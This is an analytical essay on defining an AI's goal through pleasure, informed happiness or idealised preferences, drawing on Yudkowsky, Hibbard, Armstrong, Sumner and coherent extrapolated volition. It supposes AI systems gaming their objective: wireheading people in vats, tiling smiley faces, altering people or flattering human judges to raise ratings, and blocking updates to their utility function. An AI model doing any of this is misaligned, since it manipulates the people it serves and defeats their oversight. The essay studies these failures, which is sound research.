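Freedom, friendship and knowledge may make people happy, but Yudkowsky argues that whether an AI that maximises happiness would provide them depends on how much power it has. A weak AI might well give people more freedom, because that is one of the few ways it can make them happier. A powerful AI has many other options, and will choose freedom only if nothing else produces more happiness.

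Suppose an ordinary life takes 5,000 watts of power and a vat takes 100. The AI can then keep 50 brains for every person it could have supported. If each brain is ten times as happy as that person, the vats produce 500 times as much pleasure.

Keeping the brains apart also saves resources, because isolated brains need no mental models of other people. If a thousand people all know one another, each needs a model of 999 others, which makes 999,000 models in total. The AI could also repeat a single moment, such as when someone's marriage proposal is accepted, without producing the relationship that led to it.

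In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky describes meeting Greg Stock, a futurist who argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. One commenter doubted that such a pill could work for long, because the person taking it would look for the discovery and find none. If many pleasures depend on such checks, electrodes alone may not be enough to produce permanent bliss. But an AI that can rebuild brains could presumably remove the check or supply a false memory of the discovery.

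The critic doesn't need to claim that brains in vats are the most efficient possible source of pleasure. Brains evolved to keep animals alive, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also produced pleasure as efficiently as possible. An AI that found a more efficient source would make hedonium instead, which most critics find even more objectionable.

### Whether hedonium would be happy

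In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) doubts that simple hedonium would contain any happiness. He starts with a program that stores a number called "My_happiness", keeps it at its maximum and repeatedly outputs the statement that it is ultimately happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same output would mean that the program was suffering extremely, so nothing in the program itself makes the label refer to happiness rather than suffering.

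Armstrong thinks that human thoughts have meaning because they correspond to things in the world, and because people can use them to make predictions and check the results. He compares Napoleon at Waterloo with a brain that forms by chance and goes through the same internal processes. Napoleon's thoughts are about a battle, but the chance brain's thoughts correspond to nothing around it, and its predictions fail.

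A program needs many abilities for its thoughts to have meaning. For example, a program that is happy partly because it expects to become happier must be capable of surprise and able to revise its view. If an AI runs the same blissful moment trillions of times, the expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. A program that enjoys a memory also needs a working system for storing and retrieving memories. A program with all these abilities looks like an agent with a varied life that happens to be extremely happy, and Armstrong would probably not object to a universe full of such agents.

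If Armstrong is right, an AI that maximises pleasure might have to create something much better than the critics fear. Commenters on his post were unconvinced, and one pointed out that a mind may need different things to feel pleasure than to have meaningful thoughts. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, holds that an experience has to be available throughout the system, seem to be happening now, and belong to an experienced world. An animal could meet these conditions and be as happy as any person. Armstrong's requirements might then limit how densely an AI could pack pleasure into the universe, but they would not rule out hedonium.

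Another commenter used the vat case against Armstrong, arguing that an AI could presumably produce real pleasure in disembodied human brains with hardly any worthwhile experiences. It would then be odd if a computer could produce pleasure only by creating worthwhile lives. Armstrong replied that brains which never use their memories may not be human in any important sense, since a lobotomy would make no difference to them.

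That may be true, but a brain doesn't have to be recognisably human to feel good. Armstrong's argument is most convincing for pleasures that are about something, such as pride in an achievement. The pleasure of a sweet taste doesn't seem to require accurate beliefs about the world. Even if pleasure consists in liking one's present experience, as Broad thought, a brain in a vat has a present experience, and the liking doesn't have to refer to anything else.

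Suppose, though, that pleasure does turn out to require a rich life. That would not make hedonism true, because someone who would reject the vats even if the brains were blissful already values something besides pleasure. An AI designer might still be able to use the pleasure function, since it would happen to produce good results, but the future would then depend on a disputed theory of what minds need to feel good.

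### Whether the vats would be a bad outcome

Yudkowsky told Stock that he would never take the pills, even if they were more fun than real science. He agrees that people usually do things that make them happy. But to reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only thing that matters in every decision, and he thinks that would be very hard.

In his view, full value requires both something real and someone to appreciate it, such as a scientific discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He places no value on things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room. He also cares whether people reached their situation through their own efforts, even if they could never find out that someone had arranged it for them.

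How such values combine matters a great deal when an AI can produce enormous amounts of pleasure. Suppose a good human life contains 10 units of pleasure and 20 units of other kinds of value. With the figures used earlier, the same resources would produce 5,000 units of pleasure in vats. Anyone who simply adds up the different kinds of value should prefer the vats, even if they aren't a hedonist. To reject the vats, a person has to think that pleasure loses most of its value without the other things, or that huge amounts of it count for much less than addition suggests.

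A committed hedonist accepts the outcome and tries to explain why it looks so bad. Isolation and monotony usually make people miserable, so we tend to imagine the brains as lonely or bored, although by assumption they are neither. The hedonist might ask us to compare an ordinary middle-class life with a life of the same length spent staring at a blank wall and feeling, at every moment, as good as a person can feel. The second life may sound awful only because we find it hard to imagine enjoying it.

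*Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) comes close to this view. Its author initially finds pleasure from an electrode less valuable than pleasure from music or friends, but suspects that people look down on drug-induced pleasure only because drugs tend to damage lives. The author finds no real reason to discount stimulated pleasure, but is repelled by the thought of a government forcing it on people who refuse. The author does not decide whether hedonism or this intuition is mistaken.

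In the vat case, the AI forces the stimulation on everyone. A hedonist can object to force when it causes distress, but here the distress ends as soon as the stimulation begins, and an hour of fear counts for very little against centuries of pleasure.

Another defence of hedonism came from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who argued that if Yudkowsky values scientific discovery, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is his real goal. This argument makes hedonism true by definition, because "happiness" then means whatever a person ultimately wants. It doesn't help the pleasure function, since an AI with a detector for pleasant brain states would still build vats.

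### Experiments with Nozick's machine

For decades philosophers relied on Nozick's guess that most people would refuse his machine. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version on students, asking them to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students about Nozick's case and about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Boris had nearly all his best experiences there and must now choose where to spend the rest of his life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, recruited Americans online and asked about a machine containing no other real people.

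| Study | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for a maximum security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave to be a millionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Choose for Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Choose for Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
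| Weijers (2018) | Enter a private machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, but friends and family have all entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

Rowland says that Weijers's group for the happier machine had 82 people. A note in Weijers's paper gives 77, which fits the reported 54.5% better, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 rounds to that percentage.

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The Monaco version supports this explanation. Someone who cares about reality should leave the machine, and so should someone who cares about pleasure, if they expect to enjoy being a millionaire artist, yet half the students chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still appeals to status quo bias and adds that people may be averse to risk.

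Rowland points out that reversing the choice doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. People may also have a more sensible reason to stay, which the philosopher Basil Smith suggested is that they don't want to lose their existing relationships. Weijers's 2018 results fit this well, since support for the machine rose by 26 percentage points when friends and family were no longer available outside.

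Status quo bias also explains only part of the difference between Nozick's case and Boris's. In 2018 Weijers attributed about 16 percentage points of it to removing various distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Evidence for the last effect is weak. In an earlier version from 2011, 45 of 93 students chose the machine for a stranger with an ordinary past, compared with 75 of 124 for a stranger whose past was divided, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the later experiment, it seems that chance could easily have produced the difference.

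In Rowland's experiment, 73 of 81 people preferred reality when the machine offered no extra pleasure. This shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopaedia also notes that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should make that choice, in case reality matters, so the result is less clear evidence against hedonism than it looks.

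People seem to object less to unearned pleasure than to losing contact with the world. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them among real things and people. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%.

Some participants also fail to imagine the case as described. In Weijers's earlier study, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine seemed to ignore the stated conditions, for example by worrying that it might break down. Guido Löhr found such failures among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did, so training in philosophy does not seem to help.

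None of these machines is much like the vats, because each either offers people a life or leaves them in the one they have. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) tested a closer case by asking participants at a university in China about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant pleasure, similar to a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future that we should want to achieve.

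The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that participants may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, and that talk of everyone being on it may have prompted moral judgements. Philosophers who study well-being want to exclude moral judgements because they are asking only what is good for the person in the machine. But the designer of a utility function has no reason to exclude them, since the AI's actions will affect everybody. Boredom and disgust are more serious worries, and status quo bias could also have affected the answers. A fairer test would also ask people whether they would switch the machine off if everyone were already on it.

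Even so, 5.3% is far below the support for any machine that offers a simulated life, and it suggests that very few people would choose the vats for humanity. The majority could be wrong, as a hedonist will say, but a designer would need to be very confident in hedonism to impose such a future on people who reject it.

### A wrong target or an unclear one

The vat case assumes that the AI recognises pleasure perfectly, so it doesn't show that happiness is hard to define. With a faulty definition, the tanks might contain brains that crave stimulation they don't enjoy, or brains that produce the right scan but feel nothing. Hedonists would condemn those outcomes too, and would blame the definition rather than hedonism, so the critic's argument works only if the brains are in genuine bliss.

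The case is therefore evidence that a utility function over pleasure specifies the wrong goal, but it isn't direct evidence of how long the function has to be. The vats would be just as objectionable if pleasure had a one-line definition. Someone who welcomes the vats would still have to tell the AI which systems can feel pleasure and how to compare pleasures.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "happiness". Many people would refuse to call the brains happy because they use the word partly to say that a life is going well. A definition of happiness in that sense has to include whatever makes a life go well, so it could be very long. The hedonist's definition looked short because it covered only a feeling.

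The case counts against only one short definition, and another might have the right target. Yudkowsky tries to make this seem unlikely with an imagined conversation about "worthwhile happiness", in which an instructor keeps correcting a machine's proposals.

### Repairing the definition

The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny programs that use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward each action will bring. A basic version takes only a few lines of code, so the definition that leads to this universe can be very short. To exclude these programs, the instructor has to say which systems count, perhaps by requiring a human brain. The definition then has to include everything needed to recognise one.

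The machine next proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, which is essentially the vat case. To exclude it, the instructor needs a rule about how pleasure may be caused. A ban on direct electrical stimulation is short but still allows drugs, and a ban on drugs would exclude coffee and antidepressants. The machine can't use a description of the brain to decide which causes to allow, because coffee and the wire both act on the brain.

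A simulated world is harder to exclude. The person in it enjoys conversations, successes and a loving marriage, but the other people are images without minds. Someone with a real husband and someone with a perfect imitation of one could have identical brain states, so a definition based only on brain states must score them equally, however long it is. The program now has to compare what people believe with what is true. It also has to specify which truths matter, because, as the essay *contact with reality* points out, plugging into a machine does not settle what sort of contact with reality a person has. For example, several conscious people could share a simulation and form real friendships in imaginary surroundings.

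If the instructor therefore insists on real relationships, the AI could manufacture conscious companions who can't help adoring the people it gives them to. The companions are real and their affection is sincere, so the instructor has to explain what is still wrong. The answer might involve freedom, which Yudkowsky mentions when he objects to a hidden puppet master controlling people's lives.

An intelligent machine could work out any correction that its earlier instructions implied, so each correction that people have to add must contain new information. Yudkowsky concludes that writing the whole definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats, which he considers impossible.

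But a series of corrections can also come to an end. Someone explaining leap years might start by saying that every fourth year is one, then add that century years such as 1900 are exceptions, and then that every fourth century year, such as 2000, is a leap year after all. Each correction adds information, but the finished rule fits into a sentence. We can't tell from the few corrections in Yudkowsky's conversation whether the list stops soon or runs to thousands. He calls the conversation "a very bad example" that may still provide an important intuition, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the machine keeps running into new questions.

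The corrections may also have a common source, since most are complaints people would make if they learned the truth about their situation. Someone with an imitation husband would be devastated to find out, and someone whose friends had no choice about liking them would probably be less pleased with those friendships. The instructor might then be able to drop the list and tell the machine to count only what people would still be happy about if they knew the facts.

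## Happiness as people would judge it if informed

Extrapolated happiness depends on how people would feel if they knew the relevant facts. If a woman would be distressed to learn that her husband is a mindless imitation of a person, her marriage scores lower than a real one.

The target is still happiness, but people want some things that don't make them happy. A witness may want to testify truthfully against her brother but take no joy in it, however much she knows. Someone with severe depression may want their children to do well but feel nothing on hearing that they have. Idealised preferences would include these wants. Idealising preferences also improves a person's reasoning and reflection, while extrapolating happiness changes only what the person knows.

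To score a history by its pleasure, a program reads people's brains as they are in that history. Scoring it by extrapolated happiness requires a judge as well as the history, and the judge can come from a different time.

### Sumner and Feldman

The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a theory of this kind in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. He held that a life goes well for someone if they are authentically happy with it, meaning that their satisfaction with their life is informed and autonomous. He did not require every belief behind that satisfaction to be true. Information matters only if it would change how the person feels about their life, given their own priorities. If a woman discovers that her partner deceived her for years, Sumner leaves it to her to decide whether those years were a sham, or whether she was happy and nothing else matters.

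The autonomy condition excludes satisfaction that comes from manipulation, or from a life in which someone has learned to expect very little. It would discount the happiness of companions whom an AI has built to adore their partners, even if the companions knew how they came to exist and adored their partners anyway.

Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted attitudinal hedonism compares what people are pleased about with the facts, so it doesn't need anyone to judge their happiness. Suppose it counts pleasure in something false at a tenth of its strength. A woman who takes 10 units of pleasure in an imitation husband's love then adds only 1 unit to the total, even if she wouldn't care when she learned the truth. Sumner's theory would count all 10 units in that case, because she wouldn't care.

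Truth adjustment does little to rule out keeping brains in vats in permanent bliss. Such a brain may be pleased only about how wonderful it feels. Since it does feel wonderful, there is no false pleasure to discount. Sumner's autonomy condition works better, because a brain that approves of its life only because of an electrode isn't judging for itself. But parents and friends shape people's judgments too, so a program would need a rule for distinguishing their influence from manipulation.

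### Hibbard's first proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested a cruder way to make AI pursue human happiness. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. Hibbard saw that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he recommended a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

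Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would consider long-term effects. It would learn to associate happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

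Hibbard's example undermines his argument. He cares about his wife, so the sound matters to him as a sign of how she is. A machine that gets its reward from the sound has no such reason to choose her over the recording. If the machine looked further ahead, it would avoid giving people drugs that eventually make them miserable, but it would also rate giving them a drug without that drawback very highly.

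### The tiny smiling faces

In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether both count as smiles. Suppose an AI's training data contains human smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all the labels, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces, because the data contains no such faces. Which rule the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others.

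Yudkowsky illustrates the number of possible rules with black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining ways, so even a billion examples would leave an unimaginably large number.

This count alone doesn't show that a concept is hard to learn, since it applies equally to recognising cats, which machines learn to do well. Yudkowsky also needs his claim that the boundaries of a concept like happiness depend on human values in ways that ordinary examples don't reveal. He points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because the Greeks never faced the question. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile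 partly because he knows what he wants the AI to do, whereas someone classifying paintings might find it equally obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling.

Recognising human smiles perfectly would not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently powerful AI would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies.

By then, Hibbard no longer proposed hard-wired recognition. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he quoted a 2004 revision in which machines keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people they currently recognise reinforce this learning by agreeing with it. Two days later, in a second email with the same subject line (2006), he asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version. The AI would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, treat the dead as maximally unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people,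 and model what makes each person happy in the long term.

Yudkowsky replied to the 2004 revision that the AI would mass-produce things that resemble programmers and say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. This objection is less convincing against the stronger version, since people wouldn't mistake such things for humans. But an AI that recognises humans perfectly can still change them.

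### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard (2012) conceded this point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the smiley-face argument moot.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that Hibbard's original AI would build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. Soares says in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged this flaw, but Hibbard's note concedes only that the AI would modify real people. A better recogniser might exclude the figures, but it would correctly classify the modified people as human and happy.

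Soares adds that banning particular methods, such as drugs or brain stimulation, is unlikely to help, because the AI will look for another way to get a high score.

### Present people judging future worlds

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) tries to remove the AI's incentive to change people. His design starts with an AI that only observes. Each person talks to a separate artificial assistant, and the observing AI learns a statistical model of the world that includes these people. A second AI then uses the model to choose actions.

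The designers list the people whose judgements will count, all of whom are alive when the second AI starts. If someone is too young to judge, the AI consults its model of their parent or guardian. The AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because they aren't on the list.

Let u(d, s, h) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that person d, as they are at time s, would give to a possible history h. In Hibbard's first version, s is the time at which h ends. The AI predicts what each person will be like then and asks this predicted person to rate their recent experience. The AI can therefore raise the rating by altering the person. Someone it kept blissful in a vat might well answer 1, if they were still able to answer.

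The corrected version sets s to the present. The AI runs its model once for the present and once for the possible future, and connects the two. The modelled present-day person explores the future through a simulation with pictures and sound, choosing what to look at, and then rates that future. Changing what people will be like no longer changes who does the rating. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compares this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer.

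The person sees only a short interval at the end of each history. The AI covers a longer future by scoring successive moments in this way and adding up the scores, discounting later ones. Nobody judges a whole life at once. This could matter for the woman with the imitation husband, because someone who sees only one pleasant evening of her marriage might never find out that he is an imitation.

Since the model is probabilistic, the AI averages each person's possible answers, weighted by their probability. It then combines the n people on the list as

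U(h) = (1/n) Σ f(u(d, now, h)),

where f is a curve that rises more slowly at higher ratings. Hibbard doesn't fix the curve, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 would meet his conditions. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 would then add 0.135 to the sum, about twice as much as the 0.065 from raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9. He considered maximising the lowest rating instead, but then one inconsolable person could make every future look equally bad. If the model predicts that someone will be dead when the AI consults them, they count as 0, so the AI can't improve the average by killing people who give low ratings.

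The AI can't compute all this exactly with the resources of this universe, as Hibbard acknowledges, so it would have to sample possible futures and approximate.

His modelled people can rate futures for any reason, selfish or altruistic, so the design no longer measures happiness itself. The design would measure something close to extrapolated happiness if the AI instead asked them how happy they would be about each future.

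### Feeling something and hearing about it

A suggestion from an online forum is similar but simpler. Suppose we can write a function feel(x) that predicts how a person would feel in situation x. Then feel(told about x) predicts how they would feel on learning about x. Here are some invented scores, with 0 as neutral.

| Situation x | feel(x) | feel(told about x) |
|---|---|---|
| A good marriage | 20 | 15 |
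| A marriage to a perfect imitation | 20 | −40 |
| Permanent bliss in a vat | 100 | −60 |

An AI that maximises feel(x) chooses the vat and is indifferent between the marriages. An AI that maximises feel(told about x) chooses the good marriage, because the person reacts to the facts about each situation, including facts they would never notice while living in it. This AI also rejects the vat, because the vat's pleasure comes from electrodes, and someone who only hears about the vat isn't attached to them.

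This works only if the person hears the news outside the vat. If the AI tells a brain the news while stimulating it, the brain will feel wonderful about that too. Hibbard's two versions differ in the same way.

The simple comparison also gives wrong answers when the alternatives matter. A patient who hears only that she will have a painful eye operation will be dismayed, but she may be relieved if she also hears that she would otherwise go blind. In the fuller version of the forum suggestion, the person therefore learns about x, how it would feel, and all the other possible situations. If a description is enough to convey how pleasant the vat is, someone who still rejects it can't be doing so because they underestimate the pleasure.

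Nobody could hold all the alternatives in mind. Just 50 yes-or-no features give about 10¹⁵ different situations, and hearing about one every second would take about 36 million years. The person who made the suggestion worried that the simulated listener would be worn out. Comparing each situation with one standard alternative, such as the world as it is now, would be more practical, but the designers would have to choose the standard.

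Another forum member objected that whatever maximised the score would be a wireheading stimulus. The member who had made the suggestion doubted that a verbal description could affect anyone as strongly as an electrode. That seems plausible, but a description could cause trouble just by pleasing the listener more than an honest account of a good future would. An AI might create a mediocre world whose description is extremely funny or flattering. Hibbard's simulation gives the judge much more information than a description does, so it also gives the AI more ways to influence the judge.

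Feelings on hearing news are also a poor measure of quantity. Someone who learns that a million strangers have escaped a famine doesn't feel a thousand times happier than someone who learns that a thousand have.

### What the definition has to include

The program needs a model of each judge, which it could build from a brain scan or from long observation. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argues that since people learn what their close companions value, much more intelligent machines should be able to do so too. But a program that searches for the highest predicted rating will tend to choose futures whose ratings its model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 futures that people would rate at 0.6, and its predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.92, so the program would choose that future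 over one it correctly predicts people would rate at 0.9.

This approach also needs a rule for which facts to present. Sumner's test would include any fact that changes how the person feels, but such a fact doesn't always show that the earlier feeling was mistaken. A man who hears a long account of the bacteria in human mouths may stop enjoying kisses, but few people would conclude that his earlier happiness was a mistake. The rule has to leave out facts like these while still including the fact about the imitation husband.

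A hedonist can object that a judge who only looks at the vat doesn't learn the most important fact about it, which is what the bliss feels like. Hibbard admits that visualising a future is less accurate than experiencing it. But if the simulation let the judge feel the bliss, the judge might approve only because people in bliss approve of things. Asking the judge again after the feeling has worn off might help, but memories of intense pleasure may be unreliable too.

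Framing can change an answer even when the facts stay the same. Hibbard describes experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and researchers secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Many happily explained why they had chosen it. He expects averaging over many people to filter out such inconsistencies, and it will if their errors are independent. With individual errors of 0.2, the average of 10,000 ratings has an error of 0.002. But if a flattering presentation raises everyone's rating by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1.

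In Hibbard's design, the AI benefits from high ratings and also supplies the software that shows people the futures they rate. People's freedom to look around gives some protection against a misleading presentation. The designers could add more by fixing the method of presentation before the AI starts choosing actions, or by showing each future in several ways and distrusting ratings that vary a lot.

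Finally, the definition has to stop the AI from altering the people who judge. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that an AI told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to change them. Using present-day people as judges removes that incentive, but the future would then be governed according to old opinions. Hibbard thinks this would be a catastrophe, and asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore periodically updates its models of people and their values.

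The updates bring back part of the problem, because present people might approve of a mild change to their own personalities, and the changed people would then judge the next proposal. After many rounds, humanity could accept something that the original judges would have found horrifying, even though each group approved of its own step. Hibbard leaves open how people today would rate futures in which their values change. He also recognises that an AI maximising its current utility function may try to block the updates, and proposes a further design to prevent this.

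People can be happy about foolish things even when they have been told the truth and no one has altered their judgement. A gambler who knows the exact odds of a lottery may still be delighted to have spent his savings on tickets.

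## Idealised preferences

After a month of careful thought, the gambler might regret buying his lottery tickets. His idealised preferences would then count against buying them, although his extrapolated happiness counts in favour.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has obeyed Fred without helping him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

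A preference is satisfied when the thing a person wants really happens. Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish this from merely believing it has happened. If a woman wants a husband who loves her, a perfect imitation of one doesn't satisfy that preference, even if she never finds out. Permanent bliss in a vat would satisfy the preferences only of people who would want it on reflection.

### The philosophers' versions

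Philosophers proposed definitions of this kind well before anyone suggested giving one to an AI. They were trying to say what is good for a person, or what value is.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) idealises preferences only by improving the information people have in mind. Brandt imagined a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant facts, at the right moments, without praise or blame from anyone. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment. A man who avoids dogs because one bit him when he was three would probably stop wanting to avoid them after enough vivid reminders that most dogs are harmless. But a very strange desire could also survive, and it would then count as rational.

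In 1986, Peter Railton introduced an adviser, who is a fully informed version of the person being advised. His account depends on what this adviser wants for the real person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, though he need not want any himself.

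Michael Smith used the example of a defeated squash player to show that what an idealised person would want for himself can differ from what he would advise his actual self to do. The player is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry one to leave the court, because he might hit his opponent if he went near him. A program that copied the calm player's wishes for himself would wrongly instruct the angry player to shake hands. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith also required the idealised person to make their desires more coherent and unified, and he expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, in which case an AI could consult almost anyone.

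David Lewis (1989) argued that to value something is to want to want it. A drug addict may want heroin without valuing it. On his account, something is a value if people would want to want it after imagining it as fully as they could.

### Whose preferences count

Arbital's one-line definition leaves nearly all the work to the phrase "idealised reflection". With more of the parts showing, the utility of a history h might be

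U(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ q(R(bᵢ), h).

Here bᵢ is a scan of person i's brain, R turns the scan into a model of that person with better information and reasoning, q extracts the improved person's rating of h, and wᵢ is the rating's weight. A program could instead extract the person's present preferences and then improve them, which may give a different answer.

The program needs a list of people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses the humans who exist now. This gives idealised preferences an advantage over pleasure, because scans of living people can replace a general rule for recognising minds. The people on the list can decide how much mice, future generations and digital minds matter. However, a mouse then counts only as far as humans would care about it on reflection.

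Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, counts the preferences of other creatures directly, so he has to decide which things have preferences. He would give a tiny weight to a thermostat's "preference" for a room at 22.5 degrees, but he would rather thwart the preferences of ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

Some humans are also difficult cases. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult, so extrapolating the baby's own wishes might produce a strange "super-infant" instead. People with Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem. He would let the extrapolated wishes of the majority of humanity determine what happens to infants and whether chimpanzees are included. This is not fully neutral, since chimpanzees have no say in their own inclusion.

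### Finding a preference in a brain

People often choose inconsistently, so the program needs a rule for inferring their preferences from their brains. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that part of the inconsistency comes from the brain having several valuation systems. A "model-free" system repeats actions that worked before, even when the situation has changed, while a "model-based" system evaluates actions by their predicted outcomes. The model-based system may contain a fairly consistent utility function that is hard to see in people's behaviour because the model-free system also influences their choices. The program could then ignore the model-free system if people would, on reflection, reject its influence.

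In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values, and proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. This would give the program something specific to look for, much as the hedonic hotspots do for pleasure, but someone would still have to find these representations.

Tomasik compares a choice to an election among parts of the brain. If 55% of the votes are for staying up to answer an online comment and 45% are for going to bed, the person stays up, with a net preference of 10%. It usually makes little difference whether the program reads the votes or the result. The difference would matter in an artificial mind where a signal changes sign between the emotional centre and the motivational centre, so that the mind seeks out whatever makes it suffer. Its behaviour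 would express a preference for torture even though most of its votes were against it.

Tomasik would give a lot of weight to the votes in such a case. He is more cautious about real people, because outsiders who claim to know what someone's neurons want may be mistaken and may abuse their power. The votes he has in mind are largely hedonic, so a program that counted them would partly measure pleasure.

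### Improving a person

The designer has to choose which facts to supply, how long the person reflects, whether they reflect alone and what they may learn about themselves. According to Arbital, the idealised people should know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Brandt's idealisation is much more limited, since it uses only information available in the person's own era.

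Better self-knowledge alone can change a preference. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who campaigns for a ban on green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart. After seeing a printout of their emotions, they notice a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change their mind.

More arguments help only if they persuade people by being good arguments. A rotating pattern of pixels might in principle change someone's values by acting on the brain, and a search through everything that changes minds could find such a pattern. The LessWrong definition therefore excludes anything that hacks the brain. It distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds by using the conditions that people themselves would endorse for doing so. Leaving this question, too, to the people in the scans keeps the definition short, but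 it assumes that they can answer it before the improvement has taken place.

### Combining the results

Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. Tomasik thinks that if Dorothy cares twice as strongly as Chris, the towers should not be built.

But a utility function that represents someone's choices doesn't show how strongly they care. Multiplying all of Dorothy's utilities by 1,000 leaves every choice she makes unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices whether to use the larger numbers. One common remedy is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Chris then scores 1 with the towers and 0 without them, Dorothy scores the reverse, and they tie. To reflect that Dorothy cares twice as much, the program needs some other measure of strength, perhaps taken from the brain.

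Tomasik also considers someone who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everything everyone else wants. He would treat it as extremely strong but finite. Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also keeps the preference finite, but it gives a person with mild wishes as much influence as a person in agony.

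### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes combining people's preferences by extrapolating them all and acting where the results agree. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

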